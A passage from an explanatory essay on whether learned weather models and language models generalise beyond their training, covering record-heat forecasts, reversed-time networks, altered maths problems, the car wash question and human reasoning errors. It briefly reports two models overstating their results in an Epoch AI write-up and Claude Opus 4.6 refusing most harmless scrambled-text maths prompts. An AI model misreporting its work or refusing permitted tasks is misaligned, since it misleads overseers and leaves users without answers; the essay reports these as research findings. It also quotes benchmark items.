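A more direct comparison uses systems that give probabilities themselves. ECMWF runs its model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions to produce an ensemble, and the share of runs that exceed a record serves as the probability of a new one. Newer learned models also produce ensembles. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar problems with records because they learn from the same history, and Physics World reported that the team was testing them.

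Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, and from ECMWF's ensemble. They also included a version of the ECMWF ensemble they had corrected statistically, because weather services rarely issue raw forecasts. The correction uses forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to adjust the ensemble's average and spread at each location.

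The table gives their results for record heat. The first column covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead, and the others cover three days ahead. The last column is based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. The score includes every day, so it penalises false alarms as well as missed records.

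| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records observed for each one forecast | Improvement in Brier score over raw ECMWF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The first column shows a striking advantage for the learned models, but it covers only records that happened, a flaw the paper warns about. An ensemble can do well on it by forecasting too many records, as the corrected ensemble did. The Brier score is better evidence. It also favours the learned models, though the correction closes more than half of the gap between raw ECMWF and WeatherNext 2.

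If a simple correction based on two earlier years recovers most of the heat records that the physics-based model missed, the model's equations could probably produce such heat. The raw ensemble's runs were too similar to one another and too often cooler than the weather that followed.

These results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. With ERA5 as the truth, WeatherNext 2 had a worse Brier score than the raw ECMWF ensemble for records three days ahead. But measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported the main result. When judged against them, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days.

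Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether the advantage lasts when the weather goes far beyond the old record. They measured the margin in units of the usual year-to-year variation in each place's monthly extreme. Their score covers both the probability and the severity of a record on all days. For heat two days ahead, four learned ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble by 18–34% at the old record and by 55–62% at two units beyond it. If the learned models had an implicit cap on their forecasts, we would expect their advantage to shrink as the margin grew.

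The larger figures call for caution. Only 28 cases in the year went more than two units beyond a heat record, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave. Most of WeatherNext 2's advantage came from cases where no such heat occurred, because ECMWF's ensemble predicted it about eight times as often as it happened. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but on the 28 cases where the heat did occur, WeatherNext 2's overall forecast was 18% worse than ECMWF's by a related measure.

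For extreme cold, the gains came more from cases where the event occurred. At two units beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's error on those cases was about half that of ECMWF's ensemble.

The wind results were weaker. Two days ahead and at the old record, three of the four learned ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble by 16–19%. Ten days ahead and two units beyond the record, two of those three were about 5% worse than ECMWF's. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was worse than ECMWF's at every margin and forecast length.

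In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) studied 178 tropical cyclones from 2021–2023 and 2025 and found a similar split between forecasts of location and peak wind strength. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough usable forecasts, WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than ECMWF's ensemble did. It also located the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately, but its peak winds were too weak.

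Chalumeau and colleagues also examined whether stronger winds went with lower pressure in the forecast storms, as they do in real ones. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.88 for ECMWF's analysis, even though WeatherNext 2's training scored each variable at each place separately and never directly rewarded the right combination of the two. The researchers do not claim that the model has learned the physical mechanism. A model can get this relationship nearly right and still underestimate how strong a storm will be.

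### Do these results answer the experiment with withheld storms?

They do not, because none of these studies removed strong storms or extreme heat from the training data. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and Sun and colleagues found that a model can apply what it learns about strong storms in one ocean to another. So a model can forecast a local record well without extrapolating beyond everything in its training data. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out limits on extrapolation. They conclude only that such limits do not currently make learned forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble.

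The objection about averages does not undermine the experiment either. Sun and colleagues did test their models on storms that had turned out to be extreme, but they used the same storms, design and training method for every version. If averaging had caused the failure, the versions trained with strong storms would have failed too.

The experiment tested only one learned model, now an old one, on one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other models because they learn in much the same way, but nobody has shown this for the newer ensembles. The team also did not repeat the test on a physics-based model, for example by hiding strong storms from the scientists who adjust its formulas. The equations of motion would stay the same, but the adjusted formulas might work less well in storms unlike any used to check them.

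The nearest thing to a counterexample is a rainfall model called StormGen. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained it on storms in southeast Texas, withholding the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the opening hours of each withheld storm, StormGen generated 32 possible continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of these were within a factor of 1.25 of both its actual duration and its actual peak intensity.

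This shows that a learned model can produce storms beyond its training range, but it only partly answers Sun and colleagues. StormGen produces scenarios for planners and does not forecast which one will happen. The researchers also set it to generate extreme storms. It tends to make storms too long and too wet. For one part of Houston during Harvey, its middle estimate for 24 hours of rain was 268 millimetres, compared with 168 in the reference data. A model biased this way will reach the withheld range more easily than an unbiased one.

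### Forecasting the past

These comparisons all measure forecast accuracy. The evidence is stranger on whether an accurate model also behaves like the atmosphere.

Sun and colleagues checked whether FourCastNet's cyclones obeyed a basic balance of forces. Away from the surface, the push towards a cyclone's centre roughly equals the outward effect of the circling wind plus the effect of the Earth's rotation:

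g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height at which the air reaches a given pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, g is gravity and f depends on latitude. ERA5's storms satisfy this equation, but FourCastNet's did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The version trained on all the data made far more accurate forecasts than the one trained without strong storms, but its storms satisfied the equation no better.

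Hassanzadeh and colleagues went further and trained networks to run the weather backwards. They used the same design and data as for forecasting, but gave the network the later state and trained it to predict the earlier one. In physical terms, this should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase differences, much as milk stirred into coffee ends up looking the same whatever pattern it started in. When the equations of a physics-based model are run backwards, small errors grow rapidly and the equations soon break down.

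The learned model did not break down. Its predictions stayed useful for 9.1 days into the future and 6.5 days into the past, where "useful" means a correlation above 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from normal conditions.

Most learned models also lack the butterfly effect. In a physics-based simulation, tiny disturbances grow much faster than larger ones, so beyond some point, more precise measurements of today's weather hardly extend the forecast. In most learned models, disturbances of every size grow at about the same rate. If errors of every size doubled daily, measurements a thousand times as precise would always add ten days of useful forecasts. Meteorologists don't think the atmosphere behaves this way.

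Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes and record the weather only every few hours. They tested this explanation on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, could run backwards and had no butterfly effect. A network of the same design trained on every variable at the shortest time step behaved much more like the true system. Its backward predictions blew up, and tiny disturbances grew rapidly. However, its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate than the first network's.

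Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. Its four networks step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, respectively. Forecasts made with only the 24-hour network stayed useful for 9.3 days. Forecasts made with only the one-hour network showed something closer to the butterfly effect but stayed useful for 2.0 days.

The proposed explanation is that a model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small processes on large ones, so it benefits from including them without the fast-growing errors that come from tracking each one. That is plausible, but the Pangu-Weather comparison alone does not establish it. The one-hour network takes 24 steps for each step of the 24-hour network, so its errors have more chances to build up. In the simple system, networks trained only on slow variables still lacked the butterfly effect at the shortest time step. Taking more steps therefore does not by itself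 make a model more physics-like, but it could account for some of the lost accuracy. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that the one-hour network's small-scale behaviour is partly unrealistic.

Even with these doubts, the most accurate Pangu-Weather network was the least physics-like. The orbit networks showed a weaker form of the same pattern, since the one that represented force predicted positions less accurately. Higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model represents its domain more faithfully.

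Whether the less faithful model also understands less depends on what the domain includes. Leaving out detail is often good science, and many physics-based models leave out sound waves because they hardly affect the weather. The less faithful model is better at predicting large weather patterns a week ahead, but it gives the wrong answer for how fast a tiny disturbance would grow. Answering "what if" questions like this is part of understanding in the behavioural sense.

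The missing processes may matter for prediction too. Probabilistic forecasts several weeks ahead depend on how disturbances grow, and climate models have to represent small-scale processes over decades. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also ask whether missing these processes helps explain why learned models do poorly on storms stronger than any in their training data, but they have not tested that.

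## Which altered problems still defeat language models?

Researchers who want to test a weather model on an unfamiliar storm have to wait for one or leave past storms out of the training data. They can test a language model on an unfamiliar case at any time by altering a problem that it already solves. There are two ways to alter a problem, and they test different things.

A rewriting changes how a problem is presented but keeps its answer. A model that solves the original and fails the rewriting relied partly on how the original was presented. Solving both versions is weaker evidence, because a model can ignore the presentation without following the rule. For example, the fragment adder gets 2,555 + 1,444 right in either order.

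A decisive edit leaves a problem's wording almost unchanged but alters a detail that the answer depends on, such as the last digit of a sum. A model that answers the edited problem correctly must be using that detail somehow, while one that repeats its old answer is not giving it enough weight.

Either kind of alteration can also make a problem harder, for instance by putting it into code. A lower score may then show only that the new version takes more work.

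### Rewritings that defeated older models

Language models mainly learn to predict the next word of internet text. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) therefore expected them to do better on common text and common tasks, even where only one answer is right and its frequency should not matter. Tests of five models on 11 tasks supported this. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

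| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common version | Accuracy, rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher | The question | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

Suppose the letters of a cipher favour the right word over a similar one by ten to one, but the similar word is a hundred times more common in that position. A system that weighs both kinds of evidence by multiplying them will rate the wrong word ten times as likely as the right one, while a system that simply applied the cipher's rule would ignore how common the words are.

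McCoy and his co-authors used the simplest possible prompts and claimed only that rare cases are harder for these models, not that the models could never solve them. They later tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 did better than earlier models but was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, on common text than on rare text.

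The best-known altered problems come from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. According to *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026), these changes shifted some models' accuracy by up to 15%. Adding one clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%. For example, a problem about how many apples someone picked might mention that five of them were small.

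### How newer models cope with rewritings

Kutakh tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems from this set. Accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.6%. In 18 pairs the model solved only the original, and in five it solved only the altered version. The alterations were new names and numbers, so we can't infer from this result how the model would handle an irrelevant clause.

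Kutakh also had the model write and run code, but this did not make it more robust. Code carries out the arithmetic exactly, but if the model has misread the problem, the code solves the wrong one. On one problem, the model failed systematically, on every attempt and with every method, giving about 162 when the answer was 342.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) uses much stranger rewritings. It alters problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. The mildest inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others spell every word backwards, mix in the letters of a second problem, or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. When the text needs decoding, the prompt explains how, and a person could do it with pen and paper.

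GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lost up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to bypass them. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, but the user knows that, and the refusal isn't evidence of how well the model reasons.

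The open-weight models' losses are also hard to interpret. All the models performed fairly well when the rewriting replaced whole words. The large losses came from scrambled letters and grids, which break up the tokens in which a model reads text, and some models solved none of these problems. They had to decode and solve each problem within about 32,000 tokens, and the researchers counted exceeding that limit as a failure. A score of zero may therefore reflect a failure to read the problem rather than to do the mathematics.

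Even a leading model had trouble with some layouts. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when the text ran up and down the columns, though the mathematics was the same.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) tested changes that a model is more likely to meet. Golsefid altered the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic to varying degrees, producing 4,473 tests. The four models were already old by then. The strongest, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 98% of the original problems. On a measure that gives more weight to larger changes, it scored between 96% and 99% when Golsefid reworded the problems, added typing errors, changed the layout or inserted irrelevant sentences. Irrelevant sentences did lower the score of the weaker gpt-4o-mini, from 89% to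 68%. All four models did worse when the problem came with conflicting instructions, such as a command to ignore part of it.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that ordinary rewordings can still defeat stronger models. GPT-5.2's accuracy on one olympiad problem fell from 100% to 60% after a rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another fell from 60% to 30% after someone added typos. The paper gives these as examples of large drops, so they don't show how common such drops are. The accuracies are also all multiples of 10%, so the models probably attempted each version about ten times, and a fall from six successes to three could easily be luck.

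Rewriting a mathematics problem in ordinary language generally no longer lowers the best models' performance much. But a model can pass all these tests by being insensitive to wording, which is only half of what understanding a problem requires.

### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four AI assistants that they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, because the stated distance draws the model's attention away from the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash.

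The question soon went viral, and the software company Opper tried it on 53 models. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 models answered correctly on a single attempt. On ten further attempts each, five models were always right, 15 gave mixed results and 33 were always wrong, so for most models the failure was systematic. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the five that were always right. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were wrong every time.

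Opper also had a polling company ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% said "drive". The poll offered two buttons and recorded one answer per person, so it can't distinguish people who misunderstood the question from people who answered carelessly. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people tended to do better on everyday questions where models favoured the right answer more strongly.

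A correct answer to this question is also ambiguous, because a model can give it without taking into account that the car must be at the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar first answered "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument but answered "walk" every time. To test whether a model takes the car's location into account, we have to change the question.

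### What happens when the distance changes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They reasoned that if a model understands that the car has to be there, the distance should not change its answer. For comparison, they varied the distance to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

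They tested seven open-weight models, five from the Qwen family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. Instead of letting the models write an answer, they read off the probability that each gave to the words "walk" and "drive" and calculated

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

where d is the distance. A score above zero means that the model prefers walking, and each 2.3 points multiplies the odds by ten.

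A model that treats the car's presence as a requirement should have a negative score at every distance, and the curve should be flat. A model that treats it as one more consideration should follow the coffee-shop curve, moved down by some amount δ:

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ.

All seven models looked like the second kind. The correlation between each model's two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. The table gives each model's scores at 10 metres and the shortest tested distance at which it preferred driving.

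| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Drives to coffee shop from | Drives to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

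At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favours walking by about 4,400 to 1 for the coffee shop and about 130 to 1 for the car wash. The purpose of the trip cuts the odds by a factor of more than 30, but the short distance still outweighs it. This resembles the cipher example, where a popular word could outweigh the evidence for the right one.

GPT-OSS-120B prefers to drive to the car wash at every distance, so it would pass a test containing only the original question. But its preference for driving still grows with distance. It has only a weak preference for walking even when the trip is for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving is enough to produce the right answer.

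A flat curve is a demanding standard, though, because a careful person who suspected that the car might already be at the car wash would also lean slightly more towards walking at short distances. That might justify GPT-OSS-120B's results, but not those of the six models that preferred walking. The correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will be strongly correlated. The shift also isn't very constant. For Qwen3-8B, it is almost nine points at 10 metres but averages about five.

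A more serious objection is that the models had no chance to reason. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to the coffee shop even at 100 kilometres, which it probably wouldn't recommend after reasoning. The correct answers also depend on the method. When Opper asked GPT-OSS-120B to choose and give its reasoning, it said "drive" only once in ten attempts. The sweep therefore measures a model's initial preference, which reasoning may correct or make worse.

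Li and colleagues found a similar effect when models could write freely. They took 19 everyday scenarios and made the misleading cue strong, medium or weak without changing the right answer, for example by putting the car wash 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Across 14 models, including leading commercial ones, average accuracy was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one.

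### Right answers that survive for the wrong reason

A model could learn to say "drive" whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. It would pass every version of the question about getting a car washed, but fail if the person only wanted to buy a gift card at the car wash. Li and colleagues therefore built 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the sensible choice. One edit replaces a couch with a lamp. A pair entered the test only if human raters agreed on both answers.

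In July 2026, ten models answered each question seven times, choosing between two options. The table shows how often some of these models chose the option that respects the requirement, first when the requirement applied and then when the edit had removed it. The last column covers only the 16 questions like the car wash one, where something has to be at the destination.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Applies, car-wash type only |
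|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | – |

A perfect score would be 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Li and colleagues define selectivity as the first column minus the second, so a model that always makes the same choice scores zero. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro had higher selectivity than the human raters, by about one percentage point. The comparison somewhat favors the raters, because questions were selected based on the raters' own agreement.

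The best models almost never missed the requirement, but they often applied it to questions that did not have it. An ordinary benchmark would not detect this error because it includes only questions that have the requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first on such a benchmark, but it ranks fourth on selectivity.

Claude Opus 4.6's errors were also consistent across attempts. The full test, which added two more versions of each scenario, had 400 prompts. The model answered 95% of them correctly on all seven attempts, and its accuracy over all attempts was also about 95%. It must therefore have failed nearly every attempt at the remaining prompts, so a majority vote would hardly have helped.

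These questions are harder to judge than sums. Driving to buy a gift card is a little wasteful, while walking to have the car washed defeats the purpose of the trip. A cautious adviser might reasonably err toward driving, but that would not show that the adviser had noticed the difference between the two trips.

Some of Golsefid's tests also keep the surface of a mathematics problem but make it impossible to answer. When essential information was missing, the four models flagged this 92–95% of the time. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, three of them flagged it only 7–8% of the time, while the smallest, phi4-mini, did so 47% of the time. When the three didn't flag the premise, they mostly did the arithmetic and gave a number. The prompt asked for a number, which may have encouraged this, but it also asked for one in the missing-information problems. Štefánik and colleagues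 report that the accuracy of a newer model, Qwen3.5, on one olympiad problem fell from 100% to 10% when an edit made the problem unsolvable.

None of these studies covers models released after July 2026. The training data for newer models may also include the car wash question, so a correct answer to the original wording is now poor evidence that a model understands the problem.

### Does the model lack the fact or fail to use it?

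Models that answer "walk" plainly have the information that washing a car requires the car to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 20 times whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and it answered "walk" every time. When Jo followed up with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model corrected its answer in 19 of the 20 trials. The follow-up question nearly gives away the answer, but it adds no new fact.

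Jo also tried changing the prompt. Telling the model that the car was parked in the driveway raised its success rate only to 30%. Making it write down the situation and the task before answering raised the rate to 85%, and combining both with further background raised it to 100%. When the model only had to write these down, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful runs, and in terms of the person in the three failures. This fits the idea that the model had the relevant knowledge but did not use it, much as the random-walk taxi network had a map but sometimes lost track of its position.

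A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the remedy depends on the rest of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts with the structured prompt alone, but in only 0–30% of attempts when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt. One proposed reason is that the longer prompt made the model state its conclusion before writing the reasoning that might have changed it.

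Both experiments used only the version of the question where "drive" is right, so they can't rule out that the prompt just made the model more inclined to say "drive". Li and colleagues tested this possibility by trying three general prompts on their pairs with four models. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, list the necessary conditions or break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model clearly improved selectivity, by four percentage points. Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions hardly changed its answers where a requirement applied, but made it about five points more likely to act as if a requirement applied when none did. They did not test Jo's prompt, which may do better.

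### Problems that nobody had solved

These failures are hard to reconcile with what AI did in mathematics in the same year. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

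*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which the LessWrong user djbinder published in December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This suggests that AI isn't mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving something true.

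Open problems are in one respect the best test of generalisation, because a model cannot have memorised a solution that appears nowhere in its training data. Block's machine could have solved one only if its programmers had solved it first. Rewritten school problems give much weaker evidence, because a model may have seen the originals many times.

A model's solution to an open problem may still use methods from published work. The model may well have noticed that the problem resembled solved ones and adapted what worked there, as mathematicians also do. If pattern matching in this broad sense can settle questions that experts had failed to answer for decades, we can no longer infer much about a model's limits from the fact that it matches patterns.

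### Why hard successes leave easy failures open

A solved problem shows that a system can succeed, but not how often it does. Suppose a system solves a certain open problem with probability p on each attempt, and a reliable checker discards the wrong attempts. The chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is only one in a thousand, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The published result would look the same as if the system had solved the problem on the first try. Someone who asks an everyday question usually makes one attempt and has no checker, so their chance of getting a correct answer is only p.

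This does not make the mathematical results flukes. If a proof has 1,000 steps that all have to be right, a system that succeeds only once in a thousand attempts must still get about 99.3% of steps right, assuming that errors are independent and it cannot go back to fix them. Guessing would not produce that accuracy. A system can have an impressive ability and still fail often.

The count of 32 problems is similarly limited because it records which problems on a list have been solved, but not how many attempts failed or how many false proofs the systems produced. We can also learn little from it about any one system. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was internal to OpenAI, while the models in the car wash studies were publicly available.

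In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so anyone relying on those would have missed part of the failure.

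Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results do not show whether they invented their approach or recalled it. The car wash question now has the same limitation, which shows how quickly a problem can stop being new to models.

Epoch's test is a single task, and the comparison was demanding. The human method was presumably of interest because it had worked, and many other researchers' ideas from the same period will have failed. We don't know what a typical researcher would have found with the same budget. The task also differs from mathematics, which may matter a good deal. A computer can often check a proof with little computation, while assessing a training method takes expensive experiments whose results can be noisy. A system that depends on making many attempts and discarding the bad ones will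 do better at proofs.

Success at hard tasks usually tells us something about how a person will do on easier ones, but GPT-5.4's results suggest that we should be slow to assume the same of language models. The model lost only 3% of its accuracy when competition problems were written backwards, interleaved or wound around a grid, yet it chose correctly on only 47% of questions like the car-wash one. More reasoning might narrow the gap, since Golikov and colleagues ran the model at a very high reasoning setting and Li and colleagues ran it at the default. But most people who ask an everyday question will also use the default.

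## Do people fail in the same way?

When a language model solves a problem and then fails an altered version, critics often conclude that it never understood the original, assuming that anyone who did would get both right. But if people who plainly understand a subject also fail when the wording changes, then failing the altered version can't by itself show a lack of understanding.

Psychologists have known for decades that people fail in this way too. In Peter Wason's 1960s selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E alone or E and 4. Most people solve the same logical problem when the cards show people's drinks and ages and the rule is a minimum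 age for beer.

People also misapply rules they can state. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe experiments in which nearly all adults could define an even number, but they often judged numbers like 798 to be odd, presumably because of the 7 and the 9. When picking out triangles, people left out ones with three unequal sides, and some insisted these weren't really triangles.

### Soup on the table

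In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, the psychologists Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan compared 142 people with 46 language models on 433 short questions about everyday causes and positions. Each person answered 55 questions by choosing between two options, so guessing would score 50%. People were right 71% of the time, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%.

The table gives some of the questions, shortened, with the right answer in brackets. The last column shows which answer Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, preferred.

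| Question | People right | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Soup is on the stove, and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets… (warmer) | 85% | Right |
| Soup is on the table, and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets… (colder) | 31% | Wrong |
| Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets colder. The soup was on the… (table) | 95% | Wrong |
| Ali sits in a wagon and pushes on it. The wagon… (doesn't move) | 25% | Wrong |
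| A box is east of Ali, who turns around. The box is now… (east of Ali) | 36% | Wrong |

Most people missed a decisive edit that moved the soup to the table. More generally, people tended to expect an effect even when there was none. They were right 92% of the time when an action changed an object's state, but 79% of the time when it did not.

Irrelevant details also affected people's accuracy. They did slightly better on compass questions about distant places, such as Milwaukee, than about nearby objects, such as a painting (64% versus 58%). Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that people picture a city on a map, where north stays fixed when someone turns around, but picture a painting in a room, where they think in terms of left, right, front and back.

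Models tended to do badly on the same kinds of question as people. The questions fell into 22 groups, and people's accuracy across these groups correlated at 0.89 with how strongly a smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, preferred the right answers. The match was weaker on individual questions.

### Were people careless or misled?

Only about 18 people answered each question, so the percentages for single questions are rough. The 31% for soup on the table is probably 5 people out of 16, and 16 people guessing would do that badly about one time in ten. Studdiford and Lupyan therefore also tested sets of questions that differed only in the object. 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Inattention can't explain a score that low, because people who guess are still right half the time.

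They also gave the questions to a second group, whose size is given as 70 in one part of the paper and 49 in another, and later repeated the ones each person had got wrong. People often made the same mistake again, and some wrote justifications for it. They report that getting a question wrong once made a second error almost four times as likely. That figure is hard to interpret because estimating it requires repeating questions people got right too, and the paper describes repeating only the ones they got wrong. But the evidence as a whole suggests that many of these failures are systematic.

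A better defence of the people is that they read the story sensibly. Storytellers don't usually mention a stove for no reason, so a reader may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the questions are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only for the more likely answer. This defence doesn't work for the compass questions, because a box to the north of someone is still to the north after they turn around. If the defence excuses people who answer that the stew gets warmer, it also excuses models that give the same answer.

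### What makes a model answer like a person?

Similar errors can have different causes, so Studdiford and Lupyan studied the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word to another. For each question, they wrote three variants that changed the right answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south", and three that did not, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain. They estimated how much the model's answer would change if one head behaved as it did on a variant while the rest of the model processed the original. Heads that responded mainly to changes that altered the right answer were structure-sensitive, and those that responded mainly to the other changes were content-sensitive.

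The models had both content-sensitive and structure-sensitive heads, so they did represent the abstract relations. But when the researchers switched off the most content-sensitive heads, the model's pattern of right and wrong answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the structure-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The results were similar across the 15 models they examined this way.

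Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that these models resemble people because they match patterns. That may be right, but the content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, where damage affects everything the model computes afterwards. Switching them off also reduced accuracy more, so the models may have become less like people partly because they were more badly damaged. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about brains, and people could make the same errors through a different process.

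### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form and has made a mistake in using it, while one who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence in machines too. The method comes from research on infants and animals, in which researchers remove whatever might be hiding an ability and test again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float, so they probably do expect things to fall. Chimpanzees can't speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract,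 so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words but never the grammar. Since he didn't need to speak, his failure made it more likely that he lacked the ability.

Without the second case, the distinction could be used to excuse any failure. For example, someone could claim that the fragment adder knows how to carry and fails only because its table is too narrow.

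By this standard, people deserve some credit for the soup question. When the question was reversed, 95% of them worked out that soup that got colder must have been on the table. The reversed version is easier because people are told that the soup cooled, but their answers show that most can connect the soup's position with its temperature. Gemma 3 27B got that version wrong too, so its answers to these questions show no sign of hidden competence. The random-walk taxi network made far fewer illegal moves once researchers strengthened its representation of position, so it has a claim to competence much like the infants'.

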